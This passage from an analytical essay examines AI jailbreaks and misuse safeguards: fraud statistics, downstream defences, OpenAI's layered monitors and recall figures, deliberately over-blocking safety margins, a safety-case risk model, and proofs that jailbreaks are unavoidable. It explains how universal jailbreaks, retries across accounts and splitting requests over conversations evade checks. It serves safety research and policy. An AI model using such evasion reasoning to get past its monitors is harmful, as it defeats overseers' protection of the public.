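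The average hides a good deal of misery. Americans over 60 reported losses of about $7.7 billion, up 37% in a year, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The IC3 received 288,000 complaints in 2015, according to ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*, and the number has more than tripled in the decade since. Odlyzko expected some of this because he thought crime would move online along with the rest of life. He also expected countermeasures to keep it within bounds. Whether people think they have probably depends on whether they have been victims themselves.

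Fraud made up almost 85% of the losses, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). Most of the money went to people who deceived their victims, such as through fake investments or romances, and better software alone would not have saved it. More than half of the losses involved cryptocurrency, where no card company can reverse a payment. An IC3 team that tries to freeze stolen money handled cases involving $1.16 billion in 2025 and froze $679 million, or 58%. That is impressive, but small compared with the total losses. The pattern suggests that the ability to reverse a payment does at least as much to make online crime tolerable as the ability to prevent the crime.

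The FBI's report included a section on AI-related scams for the first time, according to Security Boulevard. These scams led to 22,364 complaints and cost almost $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. The totals don't show how many of the scammers jailbroke a model, and many wouldn't have needed to.

### Defences where the harm would land

A phishing email tricks its recipient into opening a harmful attachment or visiting a harmful website. Its text may say only that a project deadline is near and the recipient should click a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model that writes the email never sees. A model could be sure of refusing such requests only if it refused to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example in *AI safety is not a model property* to argue that whether an output is harmful depends mostly on its context, which a model often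 lacks. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

A chatbot can help criminals even when its safeguards hold. When it writes an ordinary email that a criminal uses for phishing, no jailbreak has taken place, so a model that nobody could jailbreak would still help with phishing. If safety requires zero failures, then no useful model is safe.

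In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor thought jailbreaks were potentially fixable. Later, in *AI as Normal Technology*, they considered the brittleness of refusals inherent and probably beyond repair, again because the model doesn't know the context. They describe an attacker who scans social media for personal details, picks targets, has a model write a message to each, and then uses the stolen passwords to get into accounts. They say none of these tasks is malicious in itself. That seems wrong about the last one, since a request to get into an account with somebody else's stolen password reveals the malicious intent. But an attacker could do that part without the model.

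They recommend putting the main defences "downstream", at the places where attackers use what a model produces. Against phishing, this means filters that scan incoming email, browsers that block malicious sites, operating systems that prevent unauthorised access, and staff training. These already exist because people were writing phishing emails long before chatbots could. For biological weapons, they would check purchases of materials, and for cyberattacks, they would help defenders find and fix flaws first.

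They call this approach resilience, meaning the capacity to keep harm small when something goes wrong. They contrast it with nonproliferation, or limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI. They argue that nonproliferation depends on one barrier, so a single leaked model or cheaper training method could undo it.

None of this justifies removing safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor say refusal training reduces harmful and biased answers and makes things harder for casual attackers. They add that the provider of a closed model can monitor requests, and that fear of suspension or prosecution may deter some people. They disagree with Pliny about safeguards more than their slogan suggests.

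### Harms with no good place to stop them

Cullen O'Keefe answered the 2024 post within weeks in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He argued that some measures make sense for the model and others for the system or the setting in which people use it. He thought blanket statements for or against either kind were unhelpful.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed some exceptions. They want models to refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They had also listed intimate images of adults made without consent, but withdrew that example because a model can't tell whether the person consented. They still thought it worthwhile for developers to block all requests for nudes. Few people lose much when such a rule blocks harmless requests, whereas a rule against writing emails would make the product useless.

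The same reasoning could justify refusals in biology. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a model would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering to be sure of not helping a bioterrorist. But a developer doesn't have to be sure. It could refuse only a narrow set of the most dangerous requests, accepting that this would annoy a few legitimate researchers and that a bioterrorist could still get some useful help. The phishing example doesn't show whether that set can be narrow enough in practice.

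Downstream defences also need a chance to intervene before the harm is done. A filter can stop a phishing email before it reaches its target, but no comparable filter protects the person humiliated by a fake intimate image, since much of the damage is done once other people have seen it. With a pathogen, a supplier may be able to stop the order for materials, but after a release the only defence left is the ordinary response to an epidemic. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan call for better screening of synthetic-biology orders, which suggests that they don't think the present screening is good enough.

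That essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts that AI has so far affected the economy like a normal technology but is much more worried about its dangers. According to the essay, he thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers didn't foresee, and he would let the government keep some products off the market. If he is right about unforeseen abilities, defenders may not know which downstream defence to build until after they need it.

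Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such restrictions would gain a few months at most, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To gain more time, a government would have to control the release of open models and perhaps ordinary access to closed ones. They agree that testing models before release could help by giving defenders more time to prepare. So the disagreement is partly about how much a few months matter, and they might matter more to hospitals with unpatched computers than to people who expect defenders to fall behind anyway.

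*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, makes the broader objection that it doesn't follow from AI's gradual effects that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. Kapoor and Narayanan have a partial answer. Their predictions about jobs assume slow adoption, but their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. They admit that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything.

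### How far the likeness goes

The comparison is hardest to defend when it comes to the worst case. Odlyzko's evidence is a run of years without a giant digital disaster. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, the security specialist Dan Geer explains why such evidence can mislead. When losses are "fat-tailed", meaning that rare events can be vastly larger than ordinary ones, the extremes almost entirely determine the average. Suppose ordinary cybercrime costs $20 billion a year, and there is also a 1% chance each year of a $10 trillion disaster. The expected cost is $120 billion a year, five sixths of it from the disaster. Yet there is about a 74% chance of going thirty years without one, and anyone judging from those years would probably put the cost far too low.

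Odlyzko told Communications of the ACM that there would surely be a digital Pearl Harbor, and he wanted governments to prepare for a quick recovery. But he also thought it fairly well established that only sophisticated adversaries with ample resources and time could launch a massive attack, which basically meant states and possibly terrorist or criminal organisations. That was a reasonable view in 2019. An AI agent that can do the work of a skilled team could let many more people attempt such an attack, and then the earlier years without one would be a poor guide to the risk.

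Lampson made an exception for national security, where the stakes are much higher and no police or courts can punish the attacker. A terrorist with a pathogen fits the exception better than the rule, particularly if he doesn't care about being caught. Yampolskiy argues that humanity would get only one chance, which would be the most extreme case of the exception.

The harms divide in a similar way by whether they can be reversed, as in Goertzel's contrast between a company breach and a released pathogen. AI-assisted fraud and much AI-assisted hacking resemble what people already live with. But the internet also causes irreversible harms, including leaked secrets and humiliating images. People put up with these mainly because they have to, so it would be strange to treat their tolerance as a reason to allow more.

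AI defenders have one clear advantage in patching. A software maker has to wait for millions of users to install an update, and some never do. The provider of a hosted model can change its classifiers once and protect every conversation from then on. But Schulhoff pointed out that a developer who fixes a language model can't be nearly as confident that the problem is gone as one who fixes an ordinary software bug.

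The victims' own software also still needs patching. Kapoor and Narayanan are reassured by what happened with earlier automated tools, which could find flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but they ended up strengthening defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. The transition was rough, though, and in the early years of the internet 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Today's schools, hospitals and small government agencies are poorly defended, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect them to be at real risk. In an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, one writer was gloomier about patching. The writer accepted that Windows 10 was far more secure than Windows XP, but judged from the number of publicised breaches that the industry was creating flaws faster than it removed them.

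The AI provider also sees more than almost anyone does on the internet. Odlyzko noted that firewalls, which filter the traffic entering a network, were becoming less effective because so much of that traffic was encrypted. A company that hosts a model can read each request and answer, and can review everything an account has asked. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is much easier to recognise a malicious user from hundreds of requests than from one. The provider still won't see the web page behind the phishing link, and a careful attacker can divide the work among several services. Users also lose privacy, which they may mind more with a chatbot than with a card company.

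These advantages disappear once a developer releases a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. Open-weight models are much like information on the internet in this respect. The likeness is not reassuring, but it strengthens the case for downstream defences, which work the same way whichever model the attacker used and remain useful if the attacker used none.

### Insecure but usable

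The comparison is quite strong evidence against demanding perfection. Billions of people use computers that a skilled attacker could break into, and most of them are better off for it. Anyone who says AI must be unbreakable before people may use it should explain why the same rule shouldn't have applied to email.

The comparison is much weaker evidence against trying to make AI safer, because it took work to make the internet usable. Gartner, a market-research company, forecast in 2025 that organisations worldwide would spend about $213 billion on information security that year. This can't be compared directly with the losses reported to the IC3, which cover only reported crimes in one country. But the size of the spending suggests that organisations think security matters, and it keeps some of those losses low.

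Odlyzko could answer that much of the spending is wasteful, since organisations ignored cheap and well-known precautions and survived. He may be right, but he also writes that nobody should neglect cybersecurity and that it makes sense to intensify efforts as society depends more on computers. He objects to panic and to rebuilding everything from scratch. In his slides, *Cybersecurity and its limitations*, he suggests thinking about "speed bumps" instead of absolute security. A safeguard that forces an attacker to spend a few thousand dollars, or to use a worse model, is a speed bump of this kind.

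The internet's history therefore doesn't support Pliny's proposal to remove guardrails. When some spam got through, email providers kept improving their filters and relied on others to catch the rest. For AI, those others include hospital administrators, companies that sell synthetic DNA, and banks. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has done little to help these groups prepare, and they blame a political system in which it is easier to give orders to a few AI companies than to coordinate thousands of organisations. Until that changes, when an AI developer says that the real defences are downstream, those defences will often not exist yet.

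## The case that safeguards work by raising cost and buying time

The main argument for safeguards is that even breakable ones are useful if they delay AI misuse until the hospitals, DNA suppliers and banks that would have to cope with it are ready.

The organisations that make this case say openly that safeguards will break. Anthropic, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the post that announced the model's return after its suspension, wrote that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI, in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), called jailbreaks "endemic" and said that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they tried. All three still think safeguards are worth having. They expect safeguards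 to require more time, skill and accounts from attackers, and so to delay the point at which dangerous help is easy to get.

Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models in question, so their assurances deserve some caution, but people can at least measure how much effort and time a jailbreak takes.

### The layers around GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 as three models: Sol (the most capable), Terra and Luna. It treated all three as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and relied on defence in depth, meaning several layers of safeguards, to keep those capabilities from attackers.

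The first layer is refusal training. In OpenAI's tests without any monitor, Sol responded safely to 94.3% of a set of severe biology prompts, slightly less often than GPT-5.5 at 95.8%. It also avoided needless refusals on 98.9% of harmless biology prompts, up from 91.7%. A slight loss of safety in exchange for far fewer needless refusals is easier to accept when other layers can catch what this one misses. OpenAI trained the model separately from the classifiers to "decorrelate" the two, so that a jailbreak that works on one is less likely to work on the other.

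While Sol or Terra writes an answer, activation classifiers monitor the numbers the model computes internally. If they detect signs that harmful content may be coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the answer, which then either resumes or ends. Luna, the cheapest of the three, runs without this layer.

All three models also have a two-stage monitor. A fast topical classifier flags conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and passes them to a "safety reasoner", a separate language model that OpenAI trained for the purpose. The reasoner classifies each answer using a list of threats and blocks the high-risk ones. Using two stages presumably saves money, because very few conversations need the second.

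Account enforcement covers a longer period, because some dangerous projects look innocent in any single exchange. OpenAI's systems also check for patterns across conversations. An account that passes a risk threshold gets an automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI can then watch the account more closely, restrict what it can do, or ban it. A business that offers GPT-5.6 inside its own product can attach an identifier to each user, so that OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the rest.

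The remaining layer, vetted access, loosens restrictions for some people. Security researchers and life-science organisations that pass checks can get help that the monitor would block for the public, though OpenAI still monitors them and withholds the most dangerous help. A developer can more reasonably be strict with everyone else if people with a legitimate need have another route. Vetted access helps less in an emergency like the one at Hugging Face, because a team responding to an attack may not have time to apply.

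OpenAI tested the combination by using more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then running the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its performance. With blocking on, the success rate under the jailbreak fell to 10.0%, and after OpenAI made further changes it fell to zero. That is a good result, but only against one attack that OpenAI already knew about. UK AISI's testers, who had more inside information than a real attacker would, still found other universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks, often within hours.

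### Reading the recall figures

OpenAI also measured the monitor's recall, the share of cases it should flag that it actually flags. On difficult test sets, recall was 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity, so the monitor missed about one biology case in 19 and one cybersecurity case in five.

The miss rate of one in five applies to the test sets, not to cyberattackers in general. The test sets mix borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators particularly wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples. OpenAI chose them to be hard, so recall on ordinary malicious requests may well be higher. Someone who gets past the monitor also faces refusal training and the risk of a ban. But recall could be much lower against a determined attacker, who rewrites a request until it works. Recall also doesn't account for false alarms, so a monitor that blocked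 every conversation would score 100%.

OpenAI's more detailed figures suggest that checking the prompt and checking the model's answer often miss the same cases. In biology, the monitor caught 87.7% of cases from the prompt and 89.7% from the answer. If those failures were independent, both checks would miss only about 1.3% of cases (12.3% of 10.3%), and the combined recall would be 98.7% instead of the reported 94.8%. In cybersecurity, the monitor caught 74.9% from the prompt and 79.8% from the answer. Independence would give a combined recall of about 95%, but the reported 80.6% is hardly better than checking the answers alone.

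This comparison assumes that the figures cover the same cases and that a catch at either check counts. If both are true, the cyber cases that get past one check nearly always get past the other. That isn't very surprising, since both checks belong to one monitor, and OpenAI's separately trained layers may miss fewer of the same cases. But shared misses are a good reason not to multiply the failure rates of several layers, because the result could be misleadingly low.

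### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

A classifier has to draw a line between harmless and harmful requests, and it will misjudge some requests near the line. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block many requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls these requests a safety margin, and it made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin reduces ordinary mistakes, and it also means a jailbreak must get further to do harm. A weak jailbreak may get a user past the point where the model normally refuses, but only into the margin, where the help was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic calls such jailbreaks minor. It considers a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, less serious than a universal one. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic considered all the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 minor, including the one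 found by Amazon researchers that had led to the suspension. The company had an interest in that verdict, but it fits Katie Moussouris's reading of the incident as ordinary defensive work. Anthropic also reported that several weaker models could find the same software flaws.

The safety margin inconveniences legitimate users. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but acknowledged that it would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. OpenAI accepted a similar tradeoff with GPT-5.6. It says Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models, but can get in the way of legitimate users.

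A wider margin can block many more legitimate requests. In the earlier illustration, 100 of a million security requests are malicious. Suppose a wider margin raises the share of malicious requests caught from 90% to 99%, and the share of legitimate requests blocked from 1% to 5%. The developer then stops nine more malicious requests and blocks about 40,000 more legitimate ones.

Both companies soften this by offering a weaker model. Anthropic sends a blocked Fable 5 request to Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI lets users retry a prompt on a less capable model. Someone fixing a routine bug will often still get a good answer. This works less well for defenders whose problems need the best model, and they are likely to ask the most suspicious-looking questions.

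A wide safety margin affects fewer legitimate users in fields where few people have good reason to make requests that resemble prohibited ones. UK AISI makes this point about misuse in general, and it may partly explain why OpenAI's monitor does better in biology than in cybersecurity.

### Ten bypasses or one

OpenAI worries more about sustained help than about a single bad answer. In its threat model for biology, OpenAI assumes that an attacker would need repeated help with recurring problems in his own laboratory. For cybersecurity, it assumes he would need dozens to hundreds of exchanges. If every exchange needs its own jailbreak, the project becomes slow and laborious.

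An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a harmful project needs 10 separate bypasses, each with an independent 20% chance of success. The chance that all 10 succeed is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million.

With a universal jailbreak, the steps are no longer independent. If one technique has a 20% chance of working and unlocks all ten steps when it does, the whole project has a 20% chance of getting past the safeguards, about two million times the previous figure. This is why OpenAI and UK AISI concentrate their testing on universal jailbreaks.

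The calculation also assumes that an attacker stops at the first failure. If each attempt succeeds 20% of the time and he can retry without limit, he needs about five attempts per step, or 50 in all, and is practically certain to finish. So the protection depends heavily on the consequences of a failed attempt. The earlier formula gives the chance of one success before a ban ends the project, and raising that chance to the tenth power gives the chance of completing all ten steps. With a 10% chance of a ban after each failure, the attacker has about a 3.5% chance of finishing. A 50% chance of a ban cuts that to about 1 in 59,000. His chance falls to the original 1 in 10 million only if every failure leads to a ban.

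In a second example, also with invented numbers, an attacker needs only one answer. If each try succeeds 1% of the time, 300 independent tries have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. If the provider bans the account after 20 suspicious tries, the chance falls to about 18%. The attacker would need 15 accounts to make all 300 tries, which is a small nuisance if opening an account takes only an email address, but a much larger one if it takes proof of identity.

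Bans do little to stop an attacker who copies a published jailbreak that works on the first try. Developers have to find and block such jailbreaks quickly, which is why Anthropic pays attention to outside reports and OpenAI keeps a rapid-response team. How quickly they need to act depends on how long an attacker would take to do real damage.

### From hours of testing to an estimate of risk

Safety engineers in other industries set out such reasoning in a safety case, which the UK Ministry of Defence defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies this definition to AI and distinguishes two kinds of argument about misuse. A developer may argue that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, much as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Once a model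 is capable enough to be dangerous, the developer has to argue that its safeguards keep the risk low.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works out how the second argument might go for an imaginary developer. Davies, whose team tests safeguards at UK AISI, is a co-author.

The developer first has experts write requests that someone following a particular route to large-scale harm would need to make. Red-teamers then try to get the model to fulfil them, and earn large sums if they succeed. Graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). This produces a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests they got fulfilled after a given time spent trying to evade the safeguards.

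Red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks, so the developer simulates bans instead. It lets them continue, tells them when they would have lost an account, and adds time to their score. To work out how much time to add, another team tries to get new accounts past the identity checks.

The next step turns delay into risk. Clymer and colleagues estimate the expected yearly damage as

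*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the average damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. Experts supply most of these quantities, partly from tests of what the model can do.

In this model, safeguards work entirely by using up the attacker's time. Say that an attacker makes *Q* requests a day and needs *r* of them, and that evading the safeguards for those *r* requests takes an extra time *E*(*r*). Then

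*p*(with safeguards, *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(without safeguards, *r*/*Q*).

The attacker ends up with the same chance of success, but it takes longer, and some people will have given up by then. To find the marginal risk, the developer subtracts the risk that would exist if it had not released the model.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 20 people a year attempt a certain attack, and anyone who finishes the work has a 10% chance of success.

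| | Days of work | Share who would persist | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 100 | 5% | 0.1 |
| Model without safeguards | 20 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Model with safeguards | 60 | 10% | 0.2 |

The unprotected model adds 0.9 successful attacks a year and the protected one adds 0.1, so the safeguards remove eight ninths of the added risk, even though every attacker who persists eventually gets past them. This is probably the best answer to the idea that a safeguard is worthless once somebody has broken it.

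The developer also has to respond to jailbreaks that people discover after release. Under Clymer and colleagues' plan, it keeps testing, watches for them on social media and black markets, and fixes the safeguards or restricts access within a month if the estimated risk is heading above an agreed limit. They simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because an attack of this kind takes a long time to carry out, so a month was fast enough. They chose the month arbitrarily, and they point out that it would be far too long if a jailbreak let somebody cause large-scale harm within days.

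They call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Nobody has good data on how many people would attempt a biological attack, or how many would give up after 40 days of jailbreaking. A developer eager to release a model could easily settle on guesses that permit it. The example covers only novices with less than $30,000, which leaves out governments and well-funded groups. The argument is also hard to make for harms that need only a few requests.

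Universal jailbreaks are a problem for this method too. Once someone has found one, further requests take little extra effort. If he publishes it, the 40 days in the example could shrink to an afternoon for everyone else until the developer blocks it. So when a red team reports how many hours a jailbreak took, the hours matter less than whether a novice could repeat or copy the work. Still, the method requires developers to state which numbers their confidence depends on, so critics can challenge those numbers directly.

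### The adaptation buffer

Even very good safeguards on a hosted model can't keep a capability away from attackers forever. As algorithms and hardware improve, models of any given skill level become cheaper to build, and eventually somebody will release one without effective safeguards.

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Governments could watch the large enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She expects that an attempt to indefinitely keep dangerous AI from spreading would become just as intrusive and would fail anyway.

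She thinks there is still work worth doing. Defenders can see a dangerous capability coming before it is widely available, and she calls the time in between an adaptation buffer. During it, governments and companies could help the operators of power grids and water systems improve their security, build the best models into defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already argued for this kind of work, which reduces the harm a capability does once it has spread. UK AISI uses the idea to explain why safeguards matter even though its testers keep breaking them. Strong defences on the most capable and widely used systems can delay low-effort misuse, which leaves time to prepare.

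The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones gives a rough idea of how long the buffer lasts. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, based on an index that combines results from many tests. Its earlier estimate was three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

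In cybersecurity, open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released that June, roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on short cyber tasks. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it roughly matched Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so by this measure the buffer has been shrinking. A long attack run was also cheaper with GLM-5.2, at an estimated $46 compared with about $85 for either Claude model.

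An average lag can hide large differences between skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a stronger model that its Chinese developer planned to release with open weights in late July. CAISI is the US government's AI testing centre. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, against a network with no active defenders, and its safeguards did nothing to stop it. But in 41 tests of writing exploits, it never achieved the most serious result, full control over what the target program runs, which the best closed models achieved about 20 times. The buffer seemed nearly gone for attacks on weakly defended networks, but some of it remained for the hardest exploits.

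The open-weight lag is only a rough guide to the buffer, which can end sooner. Attackers don't need to wait for an open model if they can cheaply jailbreak the leading closed model, or a similar one from another company that is as cheap to break as Grok 4.5. A safeguard that holds for two years may still buy only four to seven months if attackers can download an equivalent open model at that point. Better safeguards on closed models therefore have limited value unless developers also find a way to protect open ones.

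The buffer can also begin before a model's release. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Toner wants developers to go further and forecast particular dangers early, for instance by testing how much their models help people with biological weapons. When she wrote, she thought the buffer had already begun for one such danger, novices making known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving meaningful help.

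### Whether a few months are enough

Four months is a short buffer, since a hospital can take longer to approve a new computer system and a legislature can take longer to schedule a hearing. Kapoor and Narayanan, who want society to prepare in much the same ways as Toner does, doubt that restrictions on models would gain enough time to justify their drawbacks. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too difficult, to prevent attacks that do huge damage. She adds that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer at all.

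How much a delay helps depends on what defenders have to do. The maker of a web browser can find and fix many flaws in four months, especially with a model that attackers can't yet use freely. OpenAI's tests suggest that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, though the company warns that this advantage may narrow. Even partial progress reduces the damage. If defenders fix 15% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, 52% will still be vulnerable after four months, 32% after seven and 20% after ten. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a few extra months of warning before a release could help as much as a few extra months of robust safeguards after it.

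The delay also recurs with each new model. When attackers get today's best capabilities, defenders should have something better, and they can use it to look for the holes that the older model would find. Toner thinks this works to some extent in some cases, but she doesn't want to rely on it, because a better model in a laboratory doesn't protect a water company that hasn't installed the fix. If safeguards prevent some attacks during those months, the would-be victims are better off, even if nobody uses the time to prepare and the attacks resume later.

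Biology is the hardest case for this reply. Stockpiles, vaccine factories and reliable screening of DNA orders take years to build. UK AISI cautions that the cyber figures don't measure how far open-weight models lag in biology. An attacker would need months of laboratory work, which gives the authorities some extra time, but not enough to build what is missing. Defenders would have to start building when the danger first becomes foreseeable, and by Toner's account that moment has already passed.

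## Whether a jailbreak-proof model is impossible in principle

Anthropic's judgement that full resistance to jailbreaks is "probably impossible" comes from experience with models that people kept breaking. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have tried to prove that no amount of work could make a model jailbreak-proof. Such a proof would strongly support step 4 of the argument, that models will stay breakable.

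No proof can show that every model can be jailbroken, because some models cannot be, such as one that refuses every request or a bank's chatbot that can only choose among 200 answers the bank's lawyers have approved. Proofs that jailbreaks are unavoidable therefore need assumptions about how useful the model is and what kind of safeguard protects it, and how much they imply about real models depends mostly on those assumptions.

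### Behaviour that training makes rare

Refusal training makes harmful answers rarer without necessarily making them impossible. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether rare is good enough. They treat a trained model as a mixture of a badly behaved source of text, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad component before the user has typed anything. Training can make α very small. But a model adapts to the text in front of it, so a prompt changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model is now drawing on the bad component, after a prompt *s*, are

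α/(1 − α) × P₋(*s*)/P₊(*s*).

Text that the bad component is much more likely to produce than the good one therefore raises the odds. Wolf and colleagues assume that each sentence of such text adds at least β, on average, to the logarithm of the odds. If β is 10, a typical sentence multiplies the odds by about 22,000. If the odds of the bad component start at one in a million, they rise to about 1 to 45 after one sentence and 485 to 1 after two.

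Their main theorem turns this into a guarantee. They score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). However small α is, as long as it isn't zero, some prompt will bring the model's average score to within ε of the level that they assume for the bad component. The number of sentences this takes is

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4),

with natural logarithms. Setting ε at 0.1 gives these lengths:

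| Weight of the bad component before the prompt | Sentences if β = 5 | Sentences if β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10⁶ | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 in 10¹² | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| 1 in 10²⁴ | 11.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 46.8 | 23.4 |

Making the behaviour a million times rarer lengthens the required prompt by only one to three sentences. For the formula to give a prompt of 1,000 sentences at β = 10, the bad component would need a starting weight of about 1 in 10⁴³⁰⁰. If the developer draws 1,000 answers and shows the user only the best behaved, the required prompt grows by log(1,000)/10, or about 0.7 of a sentence. A protective instruction at the start of every conversation helps more, because the required prompt then grows in proportion to the instruction's length.

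Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 models, using attitudes such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration. They estimated that β was 5 to 20 and α was between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. For one model, their formula predicted that bad behaviour would take over after about three sentences, which was close to what happened. They couldn't extract a real "bad component" from the model, so they used a copy they had retrained to behave badly.

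The mathematics is careful, but the assumptions are strong. The theorem assumes that the bad component stays bad whatever anyone writes to it. It also covers a model on its own, with no classifier, and input classifiers look for the kind of text that is typical of a badly behaved source. Finally, a prompt can make any model sound disagreeable, but it doesn't give the model the chemistry knowledge needed to help with a nerve agent.

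Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They assume that safety training doesn't remove the harmful answers a model learned from its original data, and that the model doesn't give the same reply to everything. Under these and some more technical assumptions, they derive a minimum probability of jailbreaking and call jailbreaks unpreventable. They also used their analysis to modify the standard training method, and the modified version resisted jailbreaks better on two collections of harmful requests without losing general usefulness.

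### Judging what a text means

A developer might accept that the model will sometimes produce harmful text and try to catch it before the user sees it. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that no checker can do this perfectly if harm depends on what the text means.

The argument starts with computer programs, since models can write them. Imagine a program that runs a long calculation and deletes your files if the calculation ever finishes. It is harmful only if the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can work out, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. So no algorithm can sort all programs into harmful and harmless ones. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable, and Rice's theorem extends this to almost any question about what programs do.

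This part is solid, but Glukhov and colleagues accept that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. They therefore add an argument for outputs of limited length. If an answer is forbidden, an encrypted copy that the user can decrypt should be forbidden too. But any text could be an encrypted copy of any other, so a checker that doesn't know which codes the user has must forbid everything or nothing.

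The argument is valid, but its standard is so strict that even a weather forecast would be suspect, because some code exists that turns the forecast into a recipe for poison. In practice the model has to do the encoding, so a checker that can see the request or the model's internal activity has more evidence than one that sees only the final text. Glukhov and colleagues say that this argument covers only outputs, and for inputs they rely on undecidability instead.

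Their simplest point probably matters most in practice. A user who knows how the parts of a project fit together can ask for each part in a separate conversation. Even a perfect check on single answers would miss this, because each answer is permissible and only the assembled whole is forbidden. However, the user must already understand the project well enough to divide it, which excludes many novices. Monitoring across conversations, like OpenAI's, can also catch some attempts. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem, using access controls and monitoring users, and not expect machine learning to solve it.

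Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, have since shown when a guard can be exact, meaning that it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If a model could produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. An exact guard is therefore possible for a list of banned phrases but not for "no programs that would do harm", where every possible guard will be wrong about infinitely many outputs. The paper is a first-version preprint, but its central proof is short and builds on undisputed theorems.

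A guard can make infinitely many errors and still err rarely, just as infinitely many whole numbers are divisible by a trillion but people rarely run into one. Amer and colleagues prove that undecidability sets no minimum on a guard's average error. For any fixed pattern of use and any probability above zero, some guard blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks a permitted output with a lower probability than that. Their proof uses a finite list of approved texts, long enough to cover nearly everything the model is likely to produce. However, someone has to sort the list correctly, and no general procedure can do that for an undecidable policy.

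### The precedent of virus detection

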